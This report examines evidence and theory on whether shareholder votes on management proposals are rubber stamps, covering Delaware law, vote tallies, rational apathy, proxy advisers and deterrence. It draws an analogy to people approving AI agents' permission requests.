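# Shareholder votes as rubber stamps, and what they imply for human approval of AI agents' requests

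## Which decisions shareholders must approve, and how they vote

In a shareholder vote, the owners of a company's shares decide a matter that the law, a stock exchange or the company's charter does not leave to its managers. In large public companies, the voters nearly always approve what management proposes. Critics have long called these votes a rubber stamp. Defenders reply that most proposals deserve approval, and that the need for approval may keep managers from making the proposals that don't. People who supervise AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task for someone) now face a similar problem, since the agent asks for permission and the person usually grants it.

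### The decisions that the law reserves

A public company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, who buy and sell shares daily and know little about its operations. Company law therefore puts a board of directors in charge of the business, and the board hires executives to do most of the work. More large US companies have their legal home in Delaware than in any other state. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business and affairs, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

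A reserved decision is one that managers may not take without the approval of those they act for. Delaware's list is short:

| Decision | Who must act first | Default vote needed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election of directors | Nobody: the company holds an election every year | The candidates with the most votes win | Boards with staggered terms put up only some of their seats each year |
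| Change to the charter | The board | A majority of all outstanding shares | A change of name, or a simple share split in a company with one class of shares, needs no vote |
| Merger | The board | A majority of all outstanding shares | The surviving company's holders often have no vote if their shares and charter stay the same and the new shares come to 20% or less |
| Sale of all or substantially all assets | The board | A majority of all outstanding shares | A sale to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no vote |
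| Dissolution | The board | A majority of all outstanding shares | Shareholders can act without the board if every one of them consents in writing |

In all of these votes except elections, shareholders can only approve or block what the board proposes. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires directors to approve a merger agreement and declare it advisable before submitting it to shareholders, so shareholders cannot vote through a merger the board does not want. *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* sets the same sequence for charter changes. Shareholder approval also does not oblige the board to go ahead, since *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* allows directors to abandon an asset sale after shareholders have authorized it.

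The size of a decision only partly explains why shareholders vote on it. *The Shareholder's Appraisal Remedy*, by the legal scholar Bayless Manning (1962), traces the vote on asset sales to a common-law rule that let a single objecting shareholder block the sale of a company's assets. Late in the nineteenth century, state legislatures replaced that rule with statutes that let a specified majority consent. The vote therefore began as a way to make such sales easier, and Manning thought that later lawyers had misread it as a restraint on managers. He also saw no economic reason to single out asset sales as especially dangerous to shareholders. The present Delaware rules partly support his view, since a board needs shareholder approval to sell substantially all of the company's assets but can mortgage them without it, unless the charter says otherwise.

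Shareholder votes can also be binding or advisory. A binding vote decides the outcome, so a merger that needs shareholder approval cannot close without it. An advisory vote leaves the decision with the board. The best-known example is say-on-pay, the vote on executives' pay that US law has required most public companies to hold since 2011. A board that loses this vote may pay the executives anyway, though it may face angry investors at the next election. Most shareholder proposals, which investors submit, are also advisory. The votes most relevant to this report are on management proposals, which the board itself puts on the ballot.

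Director elections are sometimes closer to advisory than binding. The default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter is a plurality: the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote in favor. *Annual Meetings of Stockholders* (Stuhlmiller, Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that nearly 66% of S&P 1500 companies instead require some form of majority in uncontested elections. Even at those companies, a sitting director who falls short stays in office as a "holdover" unless the company has a resignation policy.

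### Targets, buyers and the 20% rule

Stock exchanges add to the state's list. The New York Stock Exchange requires a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing common stock or voting power. Public offerings for cash are exempt, as are certain other cash sales, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel. The NYSE rulebook also requires approval for some issues of shares to the company's own directors, officers and large shareholders. Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, adopted the rule later, setting a threshold of 25% in 1989 and lowering it to 20% the next year (Mason, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2018, *Does Shareholder Voting Matter?*).

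The exchange rule matters most for companies that buy other companies. When one public company acquires another, the target's shareholders nearly always have a say, either by voting or by choosing whether to sell their shares to the buyer, but the buyer's shareholders usually don't. *Reevaluating Shareholder Voting Rights in M&A Transactions* (Afsharipour, 2017) explains the standard technique, the triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a shell subsidiary that merges with the target. Delaware gives a vote only to shareholders of the companies that merge. The shell's only shareholder is the buyer, so the buyer's management casts the shell's shareholder vote.

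Two things can bring the buyer's shareholders back in. If the buyer pays with so many new shares that its charter does not authorize enough of them, it must ask for a charter amendment, and if the new shares reach the exchange's threshold, it must ask under the exchange's rule. Buyers can stay below the threshold by paying partly in cash, and Afsharipour describes deals in which the share component stops at 19.9%. When the food company Kraft was bidding for Cadbury, its large shareholder Warren Buffett opposed the deal in public. Kraft then cut the stock portion of its offer from above 20% to 18%, Mason and colleagues report, and no longer needed a vote. (The United Kingdom, by contrast, formerly made listed companies put large acquisitions to their own shareholders.)

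### One merger vote, step by step

Suppose a Delaware company with 100 million shares agrees to sell itself to a larger rival. The two managements negotiate a price and a contract, and the target's board passes a resolution that approves the contract and declares it advisable. The whole board must do this, because the Delaware Code bars a committee of directors from approving, or recommending to shareholders, any matter that the Code requires shareholders to approve, other than the election or removal of directors.

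The company next prepares a proxy statement, which federal securities rules require and which often runs to hundreds of pages. It describes the deal, recounts the negotiations and gives the board's recommendation. State law requires only notice at least 20 days before the meeting, with a copy of the agreement or a brief summary. The board also sets a record date, between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. Whoever owns shares on that date may vote them, even if they sell the next day and have no further stake in the result.

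In the weeks before the meeting, proxy advisers, which are firms that sell institutional investors advice on how to vote, publish their recommendations. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. How far investors follow their advice is disputed.

Hardly any shareholders attend shareholder meetings in person. They usually vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their vote, and the company's proxy card names people chosen by the company to do this. Most investors hold their shares through a broker and send their voting instructions through the broker's system. If a client sends no instructions, the exchange's rules let the broker vote the shares on routine items, such as the choice of auditor, but the shares go unvoted on non-routine items, such as a merger.

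At the meeting, which is often held online, the company needs a quorum, by default a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Suppose holders of 72 million of the 100 million outstanding shares take part, and an inspector of elections counts 49 million votes in favor, 20 million against and 3 million abstentions. The merger fails even though 71% of the votes cast are in favor, because Delaware requires a majority of all outstanding shares. Abstentions and unreturned ballots therefore have the same effect as votes against, as Stuhlmiller and colleagues explain in their guide to vote counting. The same count would have been enough in a vote under the exchange's 20% rule, which requires only a majority of the votes cast.

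In merger votes, shareholders who don't vote make approval harder, so management has to collect yes votes, and it can adjourn the meeting to gather more. The familiar picture of apathetic shareholders letting management do as it likes therefore doesn't fit these votes very well.

If shareholders approve the merger, the companies file the papers and the deal takes effect. Until then, the contract may let either board call off the deal, but the directors cannot on their own change what shareholders will receive for their shares. A buyer can also avoid a shareholder meeting by offering to buy the target's shares directly. If it ends up with as many shares as a vote would have required, it can complete the merger without a meeting.

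### Who holds the votes

Each share normally carries one vote, so the largest shareholders have the most votes. In some companies a founder or a family holds a controlling block and can decide most votes alone. Most large public companies have no such shareholder. According to *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026), the largest shareholders in a substantial majority of large public companies are the managers of index funds, which buy every company in a market index instead of picking stocks. The paper describes this arrangement as odd. People buy index funds because they doubt that anyone can predict which companies' characteristics will make them more profitable, yet the funds' managers must judge in each vote which governance arrangements are good for profits.

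Other institutions include actively managed mutual funds, pension funds, hedge funds and private wealth firms. The rest of the shares belong to individuals, who have no duty to vote. Mutual funds are under more pressure to vote. In 2003 the US securities regulator began requiring them to publish their votes, and most treat voting as part of their duty to investors. Voting is optional for a broad class of institutional managers that includes hedge funds, activists and private wealth firms. *Optional shareholder voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) found that only 44% of these managers vote on say-on-pay. Their votes still matter, because the shares they do vote are worth twice as much as those that mutual funds vote.

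### The charge that votes are rubber stamps

Manning made the classic statement of the charge in the same 1962 article. In Manning's account, the modern shareholder does not behave like an owner, but hires out capital to the managers, regards what they do with it as their business, and "always votes 'yes' on the proxy." Manning presented this as something everybody in the field already knew, and it remains a commonplace.

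In this report, a vote is a rubber stamp if shareholders would have approved the proposal whatever it said, and if needing their approval did not change the proposal. So a vote is not a rubber stamp if shareholders would have refused a worse deal, even if 99% of them approved this one. Nor is it a rubber stamp if the board got a higher price from the buyer because it feared losing the vote, even if shareholders would have approved any deal. Manning's remark concerns only the first condition.

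Two measures are common in the evidence. The pass rate is the share of proposals that voters approve, and average support is the mean percentage of votes cast in favor of a proposal. The two can differ widely. If ten proposals each pass with 51% of the vote, the pass rate is 100% and average support is 51%. Neither measures how the same voters would have voted on a worse proposal.

### An AI agent's request for approval

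A person who gives an AI agent a task also delegates most of the decisions within it. A programmer might let an agent read files and run tests freely, but require it to ask a person before it deletes data, spends money or emails a customer. Referring a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. Its simplest form is a permission prompt, a message that shows the proposed action and lets the person allow or refuse it.

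Asking a person to approve an AI agent's request is similar to reserving a decision for shareholders. Someone with limited time delegates the work but keeps a veto over a short list of actions. The side that wants to act writes the request, and it generally knows more about the matter than the person who must answer. The list can also be badly chosen, as Manning thought the legal one was. An agent might need approval for every harmless edit but not for something that could do real damage.

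Shareholders get weeks to consider a merger, while a person working with an agent may see dozens of prompts in an afternoon and give each a few seconds. But small shareholders have a fair reason not to study the proxy statement, because their votes almost never change the result. The person working with an agent usually lacks that reason, being the only voter.

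## How often shareholders approve what management proposes

Almost every management proposal at a large US company passes, and most pass by wide margins. Most US companies hold their annual meetings in the first half of the year, known as proxy season, and law firms, proxy advisers and research groups publish counts of the results afterwards. Their figures differ slightly, partly because some cover every public company and others cover only those in a stock index.

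### Pay, directors and equity plans

Say-on-pay votes are numerous and comparable. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports 2,179 of them in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US companies. Nineteen (0.9%) failed, compared with 25 (1.1%) the year before. The proxy adviser ISS puts the 2026 failure rate at 0.8%, an all-time low, and median support at 95.4%, up from 94.5% in 2025 (Ervine, 2026, *ISS Proxy Season Review*).

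Average support is a few points below the median, because a handful of very low results pull down the average but barely move the median. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports a 2026 average of 92% for the Russell 3000, and Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports 91.4% for all US public companies. The 2025 averages were 91% for the Russell 3000 and 90% for the S&P 500, according to *2025 Proxy Season Review* by Treviño, Khomenko and colleagues (2025).

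Directors do slightly better. According to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, nominees averaged just over 95% of votes cast at Russell 3000 companies in 2026, and 96.3% at S&P 500 companies. Fifty Russell 3000 directors received less than half of the votes, down from 57 in 2025, though under the plurality rule these were not necessarily defeats. Support was lower for the chairs of nominating and governance committees, whom investors hold responsible for the makeup of the board, at an average of 90.9%.

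Shareholders also rarely reject equity plans, under which companies pay executives and employees in shares, although these votes are binding. Ahmadi (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season*, found that only six companies lost a vote on an omnibus plan, which covers several types of award. Ahmadi found that average support fell slightly, while ISS found that median support rose slightly and the failure rate fell.

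### Where average support and the pass rate diverge

For pay and directors, both measures are close to their ceiling. For other proposals, they can rank the same items in opposite orders:

| Proposals voted on in 2026 (Russell 3000) | Number | Average support | Pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 2,179 | 92% | 99% | Marchis-Mouren and Lapore; average from Cooley |
| Management: limit officers' personal liability | 53 | 66% | 87% | Cooley |
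| Management: elect the whole board every year | 31 | 79% | 68% | Cooley |
| Management: remove supermajority voting rules | 47 | 77% | 57% | Cooley |
| All shareholder proposals | 398 | 24% | 8% | Marchis-Mouren and Lapore |

Proposals to limit officers' liability had less support than proposals to remove supermajority rules, yet passed far more often. Cooley attributes the low pass rates in the third and fourth rows to the approval thresholds. Many of these amendments need a supermajority of all outstanding shares, so shareholders who don't vote can defeat a change that both the board and most voters want. About 20 of the 47 proposals to remove supermajority rules failed, although only one of the 47 fell short of a majority of outstanding shares.

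A high pass rate can also hide weak support among outside investors. Twenty-six companies have asked shareholders since 2024 to approve moving their legal home from Delaware to Nevada or Texas, and 88% of these proposals passed. Nearly 70% of the companies had a controlling shareholder or insiders who held a large block of votes. Assuming that insiders voted all their shares in favor, Cooley estimates that support among other shareholders averaged 43%.

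### The same voters on shareholder proposals

Shareholders approve very few of the proposals that other shareholders submit. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 334 passed between July 2025 and June 2026, or 3.9%, down from 6.9% the season before. All 13 concerned governance, such as the rules for electing directors, and the 170 proposals on other subjects all failed. Average support was 31.2% for governance proposals, 11.2% for environmental ones and 9.6% for social ones.

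Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 30 successes among 398 votes. Their totals are larger even though they cover a shorter period, so the two teams must be counting different sets of proposals. More than nine in ten proposals failed on either count.

These results show that shareholders don't approve everything on the ballot, but they could still simply be following the board, because boards recommend their own proposals and oppose most of the others. Cases in which shareholders depart from the board's view are more informative. Westcott also counts 30 shareholder proposals that won majority support in 2026, and boards had opposed all but eight of them. At the industrial supplier Fastenal, a proposal for a report on the makeup of its workforce won only 23% support, though the board did not oppose it.

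The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike is the starkest example. A shareholder had proposed replacing its supermajority voting rules with a simple majority. The company left that proposal off the ballot, saying it conflicted with the company's own proposal to ratify the existing rules. Only 14.2% of the vote supported ratification.

### Mergers

Merger votes involve much more money than most pay votes, but shareholders reject about as few of them. Burch, Morgan and Wolf (2004), in *Is Acquiring-Firm Shareholder Approval in Stock-for-Stock Mergers Perfunctory?*, looked at the buyer's side, in deals where the buyer paid with its own shares and needed its shareholders' approval. The average approval rate was 95% of votes cast, and no vote failed, though a few deals passed only narrowly. The sample was 209 votes between 1990 and 2000, according to a survey of the research by Thomas and Tricker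 (2017), in *Shareholder Voting in Proxy Contests for Corporate Control*. (The survey gives the average as 98%.)

When the law counts all outstanding shares, as Delaware's does for a merger target, the share of votes cast makes approval look safer than it is. Thomas and Tricker cite a study by Jennifer Bethel and colleagues of 350 mergers from 1999 to 2005, in which approval averaged 95% of votes cast but only 70% of outstanding votes.

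The best count of votes by target companies' shareholders comes from Gatti (2017), *The Case for Speeding the Merger Process*. It covers 907 US mergers from 2006 to 2015 in which the target belonged to the Russell 3000 and the vote was open to contest. Shareholders voted down roughly 1% of them. Gatti also examined the margins in 392 votes from 2010 to 2015, and most were high or very high, even as a percentage of outstanding shares.

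Gatti still sees a use for the votes, mainly as a deterrent. If directors believe shareholders would reject a bad deal, they will bring fewer bad deals to a vote and bargain harder over the price of the rest. In this view, the law could keep the deterrent while requiring fewer votes. One of Gatti's suggestions is to hold a vote only when enough shareholders ask for one after reading the terms. Another is to have an independent authority pick a random fraction of signed deals for a vote, so that executives never know in advance whether theirs will face one.

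The argument is plausible and would explain the 1% rejection rate. But the rate isn't evidence for it, since indifferent shareholders would also reject very few deals.

### How far support depends on the proposal

The failed pay votes of 2026 show that shareholder approval isn't automatic, because support varies with the quality of the proposal. *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* (Maister and Sparling, 2026) reports five failed votes in the S&P 500, all involving an outsized grant of equity to an executive. Another 17 companies passed with less than 70% support. Among the 22 companies below that level, large special awards (one-off grants on top of regular pay) and pay out of line with performance were each a concern at 11. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 3* (2026) counts four failures rather than five, and attributes all of them to excessive grants to chief executives.

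Looking only at failed votes could mislead, because many other companies might make huge awards and still pass easily. Maister and Sparling therefore also looked at S&P 500 companies that had made special awards of at least $15 million, excluding awards to new hires. Among those without concentrated ownership, support never rose much above 70% when the award was $50 million or more, and four of these votes failed. Five companies won at least 80% support, all with awards of about $30 million or less.

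The terms of an award mattered as well as its size. One company got support only in the high 50s for an award of about $29 million that depended only on the passage of time and was granted as the executive moved into a smaller role. The sample is small, and 21 of the 22 companies below 70% also had an adverse recommendation from ISS, which usually comes with much lower support. So the results show that votes respond to what is in the pay package, but not that each investor studied it.

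Support also varies by type of proposal. In the ISS figures for 2026, shareholders rejected 16% of "golden parachutes", the payments executives receive when their company is sold. Shareholders usually cast this advisory vote at the same meeting as the vote on the merger. They can reject the parachute without putting the sale at risk, but if they reject the merger, they give up the buyer's price. This may partly explain why so few merger votes fail.

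The evidence that a proposal's content affects the vote is weaker for mergers. *Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*, by Tokbolat, Thompson and Le, studied 362 votes by the shareholders of UK buyers between 1997 and 2015. Votes against averaged 0.76% of those cast, with a median of 0.05% and a high of 19.7%, and no deal in the sample failed. The paper compared the share of votes against each deal with the stock market's initial reaction, measured as the change in the buyer's share price, relative to the market, over the three days around the announcement.

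Dissent was higher when the market reacted badly and when the chief executive's pay exceeded what the company's characteristics would predict. The link with pay suggests that some shareholders were voting on the management as well as the deal. A return ten percentage points worse goes with an estimated 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more dissent. That effect is statistically clear and large relative to the average dissent of 0.76%, but far too small to change a result. The extra dissent could come from a few attentive investors among many who approve by habit.

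Another, more innocent explanation for the low dissent is that most shareholders had little reason to object, since the average deal in this sample raised the buyer's share price by about 2% relative to the market.

US studies of mergers give mixed evidence on whether shareholders scrutinize the deals they vote on. Burch and colleagues found that support was higher when the buyer's shares did well around the announcement, but was not significantly related to the shares' performance over the previous year. Thomas and Tricker take this as a sign that shareholders judge the deal rather than the company's recent record. Gatti, however, found no correlation between approval and the premium, the amount by which the price exceeds the target's earlier market value. A premium is a crude measure of a deal's quality, because 20% may be generous for one company and too little for another. Still, if target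 shareholders were scrutinizing the price closely, there would probably be some correlation.

Davidoff, Fisch and Griffith (2014) tested the effect of information more directly. Shareholders often sue over a merger, and many of the suits end with the company agreeing to disclose more about the deal. If those disclosures contained unfavorable news and voters paid attention to it, support should fall. The paper found no such effect in 453 large mergers from 2005 to 2012. This result doesn't show whether voters ignored the new information or it wasn't worth knowing.

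Organized opposition makes a bigger difference. Wei Jiang and colleagues, whose work Thomas and Tricker summarize, identified 343 campaigns by activist investors against the terms of announced deals between 2000 and 2014. Support in these cases averaged 65%, far below the usual level, and the activists obtained better terms in 31% of them. Activists choose their targets, so these deals were probably worse than most, but the figures show that support for a merger can fall a long way when investors campaign against it.

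### What a failed advisory vote forces

Say-on-pay votes are only advisory, so a board can lose them year after year. Warner Bros. Discovery and Thermo Fisher Scientific, two of the S&P 500 companies that lost in 2026, had also lost in 2025.

A board that loses a vote comes under pressure to respond. ISS expects a company with low support to meet its investors and explain what it has done about their concerns. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What 2025 ISS Say on Pay Opposition May Signal for the 2026 Season* notes that a poor response can lead ISS to oppose the company's pay the next time. McCarthy and colleagues report that companies with adverse pay votes consulted their investors, and that nearly all of them won more than 80% support the following season.

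That recovery is weaker evidence of reform than it looks. Many of the worst vote results follow a one-off grant, and the next year's pay will usually look better without one, even if the board has changed nothing. The executive may also keep the grant that shareholders objected to.

Dissent that falls short of a majority may achieve even less. Tokbolat and colleagues found that UK companies whose shareholders dissented more on one acquisition went on to announce acquisitions that drew worse market reactions. They conclude that dissent informs other investors about managers' ability but doesn't discipline managers into making better acquisitions.

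### What the tallies can establish

The tallies are good evidence that shareholders seldom refuse management. They also show that approval isn't unconditional, at least for pay and voting rules, where majorities have rejected proposals. For mergers, the evidence that shareholders would refuse a bad deal consists of small differences in support and a few rejections.

No tally of votes includes the proposals that boards abandoned or never made. In October 2011 the British security company G4S announced that it would buy the Danish services group ISS (no relation to the proxy adviser), and its shares fell by more than a fifth relative to the market. The board at first planned to go ahead, but it dropped the deal after consulting shareholders, before they could vote. Their opposition stopped the deal but doesn't appear in the voting record. Tokbolat and colleagues found 12 deals that were withdrawn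 before reaching a meeting, and only this one was withdrawn because of shareholder anger.

Even when shareholders reject a deal, they may be following management's advice. The same paper describes one UK acquisition that shareholders blocked, the oil services company Sondex's purchase of Innicor, announced in 2006. By the time of the vote, Innicor had reported poor results and Sondex's own board was urging shareholders to vote against the deal.

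The voters can also change between the announcement of a deal and the vote. *Understanding the (Ir)relevance of Shareholder Votes on M&A Deals*, which covers 852 mergers from 2000 to 2015, found that long-term investors sometimes sold as much as 40% to 50% of a target's shares to hedge funds before the vote. Funds that buy hoping to collect the deal price have a strong interest in approval. A high vote in favor may therefore leave out investors who disliked the deal and sold.

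Takeover defenses show that a high pass rate reveals little about the voters. Thomas and Tricker write that shareholders once overwhelmingly approved charter amendments that made their companies harder to buy, although the stock market tended to react badly to them. By 2017, boards were reluctant to propose such amendments because they were almost certain to fail. Shareholders were now deterring the harmful proposals they had once approved, but a pass rate counts only proposals that reach a vote, so it can be equally high whether voters approve everything or boards propose only what deserves approval.

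## Why careless and careful voters can both say yes

Two theories predict that shareholders will approve almost everything. According to one, shareholders don't study proposals because the work would cost them more than it could earn them. According to the other, managers don't make bad proposals because they expect shareholders to reject them.

### The cost of an informed vote

The first theory comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 described voters in political elections as weighing effort against benefit. Studying the candidates takes time, and a single vote will almost certainly not change the result, so staying uninformed can be sensible even for people who care a great deal about who wins. The equivalent for shareholders is rational apathy, which means not studying a proposal because the effort outweighs the voter's expected gain.

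Iliev and Lowry turned this reasoning into a model of institutions that may choose whether to vote. The institution picks the largest of three payoffs:

- 0, if it does not vote.
- B, if it casts a default vote for management without doing any research. B is the small benefit of having voted minus the small cost of submitting the vote, so it can be negative.
- v·S·p − C, if it does research. S is the dollar value of its stake, p is the probability that research uncovers a problem that justifies a vote against, v is the proportional rise in the company's value from such a vote, and C is the cost of the research.

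Suppose v is 1%, p is 10% and C is $5,000. For an investor with a $2 million stake, research has an expected benefit of $2,000, less than its cost. This investor votes with management if B is positive and otherwise doesn't vote. For an investor with a $50 million stake, the expected benefit is $50,000, so research pays. The break-even stake is $5 million.

In the model, small investors therefore support management more often than large ones. In a simulation with different numbers, support fell from 93% among the smallest fifth of stakes to 82% among the largest fifth. Iliev and Lowry then added a fourth option, voting for management to keep access to it. An investor might want that access to press for changes in private, or to win business such as running the company's pension plan. They assume the value of access grows with the square of the stake, so support rises again among the largest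 holders. A yes from one of these holders may reflect a wish to keep access rather than neglect or approval of the proposal.

Mutual funds have to vote, and their easiest choice in the model is to follow a proxy adviser, which sometimes recommends voting no. So an investor who does no research can still vote no. Apathy leads to near-total approval only if the default is to side with management, or if the adviser nearly always does.

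### The chance of changing the result

Iliev and Lowry's formula has no term for the chance that a vote changes the outcome. They assume that a justified vote against a proposal raises the company's value. This is partly defensible for advisory say-on-pay votes, the subject of their data, because a board may respond to weak support even when the proposal passes. In a binding vote, a vote against a proposal that passes anyway changes much less.

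If the investor with the $50 million stake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected benefit of research falls from $50,000 to $50, while the cost is still $5,000. The break-even stake rises from $5 million to $5 billion.

A shareholder's chance of deciding a vote depends on the size of their stake and how close the vote is likely to be. If 95% support is expected, that chance is close to zero for almost everyone, but a 5% holder could decide a contested merger. High approval can therefore sustain itself, because shareholders have little reason to study a proposal that everyone expects to pass.

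Even an investor whose vote is sure to decide the outcome gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the $50 million stake is 1% of a company worth $5 billion. A sole owner could spend $5,000 on research and expect to gain $5 million. The 1% holder would pay the same $5,000 for an expected gain of $50,000, and the other $4.95 million would go to shareholders who had paid nothing. Each shareholder would rather free-ride, leaving the research to somebody else.

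Taken literally, this theory wrongly predicts that hardly anyone will vote. *Free-riders and Underdogs* (Cvijanović, Groen-Xu and Zachariadis, 2019) puts average participation in US corporate votes at 73%, even after leaving out mutual funds. Political scientists call this puzzle the voters' paradox. Part of the answer may be that submitting a vote takes little effort compared with studying a proposal. High turnout is therefore weak evidence that voters have read the proposals.

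Free-riding also affects who turns out. In Cvijanović and colleagues' model, shareholders who agree with the expected majority can leave the voting to others, while those who disagree have more reason to take part. The researchers fitted the model to votes at Russell 3000 companies from 2003 to 2011 and estimated that recorded support differed by an average of 21% from support among all shareholders, to the advantage of the minority side. So when most shareholders favor management's proposal, the count would understate their support. Across all the votes, the difference changed the result in only 3.7% of cases. But the model takes shareholders' preferences as given, so it can't show whether they had good reasons for them.

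### Shared advice and shared mistakes

*Proxy Advisory Firms' Conflicts of Interest* points out that the usual remedy for uninformed voting, in politics as well as in companies, is to make information easier to get. Proxy advisers do this by studying each proposal once for many clients. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, showed that this can make the vote's result worse, even if the adviser is honest and knows more than any single client.

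In the model, shareholders want only to raise the value of the company. Before voting, each can pay for private research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both, or do neither. Both sources are sometimes wrong. Shareholders who do their own research make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out when the votes are added up, while those who follow the same adviser all make the same mistakes.

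Suppose nine shareholders with equal stakes each do their own research, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. Now suppose all nine follow an adviser who is right 75% of the time. Each shareholder is right more often, but the majority is right only 75% of the time.

They may buy the recommendation anyway. Malenko and Malenko (2016), an earlier version of the paper, explains why with a simple case in which private research and the recommendation cost the same, and every shareholder but one is either uninformed or following the adviser. The last shareholder's choice matters only if the others split evenly, so the shareholder buys the recommendation if it is even slightly more accurate than private research. Private research would help the other shareholders more, but the last shareholder has no reason to choose it for their benefit because they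 don't pay for it.

The adviser therefore improves decisions only if its recommendations are accurate enough to make up for the private research they replace. Cheaper advice doesn't necessarily help, because an adviser with poor information maximizes its profit by charging low fees, which draws more investors away from their own research.

This harm occurs only if shareholders would otherwise have done their own research. If they would have voted blindly, as the $50 calculation suggests many would, even a mediocre adviser is an improvement. The model also explains why shareholders vote alike, but not why they vote yes. If an adviser opposed half of all proposals, shareholders would vote alike just as often but approve far fewer proposals.

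### Careful voters who ignore their doubts

Shareholders who think hard about their votes may also approve nearly everything, because most proposals are good. In *Do Shareholders Vote Strategically?*, Maug and Rydqvist (2006) modeled a vote on a proposal that may raise or lower the company's value. Each shareholder has some private information, which is right more often than not. If there are enough shareholders and they use their information well, they approve nearly all the good proposals and reject nearly all the bad ones, so the pass rate is very close to the share of proposals that are good. A pass rate of 98% would then mean that about 98% of proposals were good.

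A careful shareholder can have good reason to vote yes despite having unfavorable information. Suppose 30 shareholders with one vote each decide on a proposal that needs 20 yes votes, and one of them has mildly unfavorable information. That shareholder's vote matters only if exactly 19 of the other 29 vote yes. If those 19 all have favorable information and the other ten don't, the evidence in favor outweighs one person's doubts, and the doubter should vote yes. Voting as if one's own vote will decide the result is called strategic voting.

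If all 30 reasoned like this, the yes votes would no longer carry any information. But suppose a simple majority would be the best rule for this proposal, and the charter requires two-thirds. In one equilibrium of the model, ten shareholders then vote yes whatever they know, and the other 20 vote according to their information. The proposal passes if at least ten of those 20 favor it, so the result is about the same as under the better rule. The ten would look like rubber stamps on their own, but the group is screening proposals accurately.

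Maug and Rydqvist tested this on 14,548 management proposals from 1994 to 2003, of which only 207 failed. If shareholders vote strategically, a stricter rule should attract more yes votes and leave the pass rate about the same. Proposals that needed two-thirds got an estimated 3.5 percentage points more support than those that needed a simple majority. The pass rate was slightly lower under stricter rules, but the difference was no longer statistically clear once they left out 29 proposals that could not have passed because too few shareholders voted.

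The extra support could have other explanations. Managers might propose only their best ideas when a proposal needs more votes to pass, but ISS was not significantly more likely to endorse these proposals. Managers might also campaign harder. A general campaign should have helped both kinds of proposal, yet Maug and Rydqvist found the same pattern at 207 meetings that voted on both. This is reasonable evidence against a general campaign, but managers could still have campaigned just for the item that needed more votes.

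Their estimates of what voting achieves are less convincing. For proposals that take away shareholders' rights, they calculate that approving everything would be wrong about a third of the time, and that strategic voting under a simple majority rule would cut the error rate to below 1%. For mergers and other restructurings, approving everything would be wrong only about 0.5% of the time, so voting could improve little. But they treat the pass rate as the share of good proposals, which means assuming that the voters were mostly right. They also assume 30 independent sources of information, and there would be far fewer if many shareholders followed the same adviser.

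Barry, Pinnington and Zhao (2025), in *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting*, found that strategic voting and shared information can also make individual investors look more biased toward management than they are. The three largest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, supported 90% to 95% of management proposals, compared with 82% among small shareholders. After adjusting for what each investor knew and could infer from the others' votes, Barry and colleagues could not distinguish Vanguard's and BlackRock's underlying preferences from those of small shareholders. State Street's preferences were slightly more favorable to management.

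### Proposals that managers never make

Maug and Rydqvist leave out how managers choose their proposals. Managers who expect shareholders to reject a proposal can improve it or drop it, which is called the deterrence effect. Matsusaka and Ozbas (2012), in *Shareholder Empowerment*, worked out how much this protects shareholders.

In their model, a manager proposes an action, such as an investment, of a certain size, and shareholders can accept it or keep things as they are. Profit is highest at one size and falls equally on both sides. The manager gets private benefits from larger actions. Everyone knows this in advance.

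Suppose the most profitable investment is $100 million and the manager wants to spend $250 million. Without a vote, the manager spends $250 million, and shareholders are worse off than if the company had done nothing. With a vote, shareholders would reject that plan but accept anything up to $200 million, because $200 million is as far above the ideal as spending nothing is below it. The manager therefore proposes $200 million, and shareholders approve it.

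The pass rate is 100%, but the vote isn't a rubber stamp, because it cut $50 million from the plan and prevented a loss. Still, shareholders gain nothing from a project that could have been very profitable at the right size. A manager who wanted to spend only $150 million wouldn't have to change the plan, since shareholders prefer it to no project. In a later paper, *Managerial Accommodation, Proxy Access, and the Cost of Shareholder Empowerment* (2013), Matsusaka and Ozbas call the right to approve "weak though always beneficial".

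The threat works only if shareholders would refuse the larger plan. If the manager knows that nobody will read the proposal, the manager can ask for $250 million, and that will pass too. The voting record would be the same in both cases.

Deterrence and rational apathy also limit each other. If deterrence worked perfectly, no bad proposals would reach a vote, so p in Iliev and Lowry's formula would be zero and research would be a waste of money. Shareholders would stop reading, and managers could then get a bad proposal approved. For the investor with the $50 million stake, research costs more than it is worth once fewer than 1% of proposals have a problem, even if that investor's vote is certain to decide the outcome. The likely result is that some shareholders read some proposals and managers occasionally submit a bad one. A few readers can be enough if they can alert the rest, as activist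 investors do when they campaign against a merger.

### Two ways to get a 98% pass rate

Suppose shareholders vote on 1,000 proposals and never refuse a good one. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that they refuse.

| | Few bad proposals, careful voters | Many bad proposals, careless voters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Bad proposals refused | 20 | 20 |
| Bad proposals approved | 0 | 180 |
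| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Pass rate | 98% | 98% |

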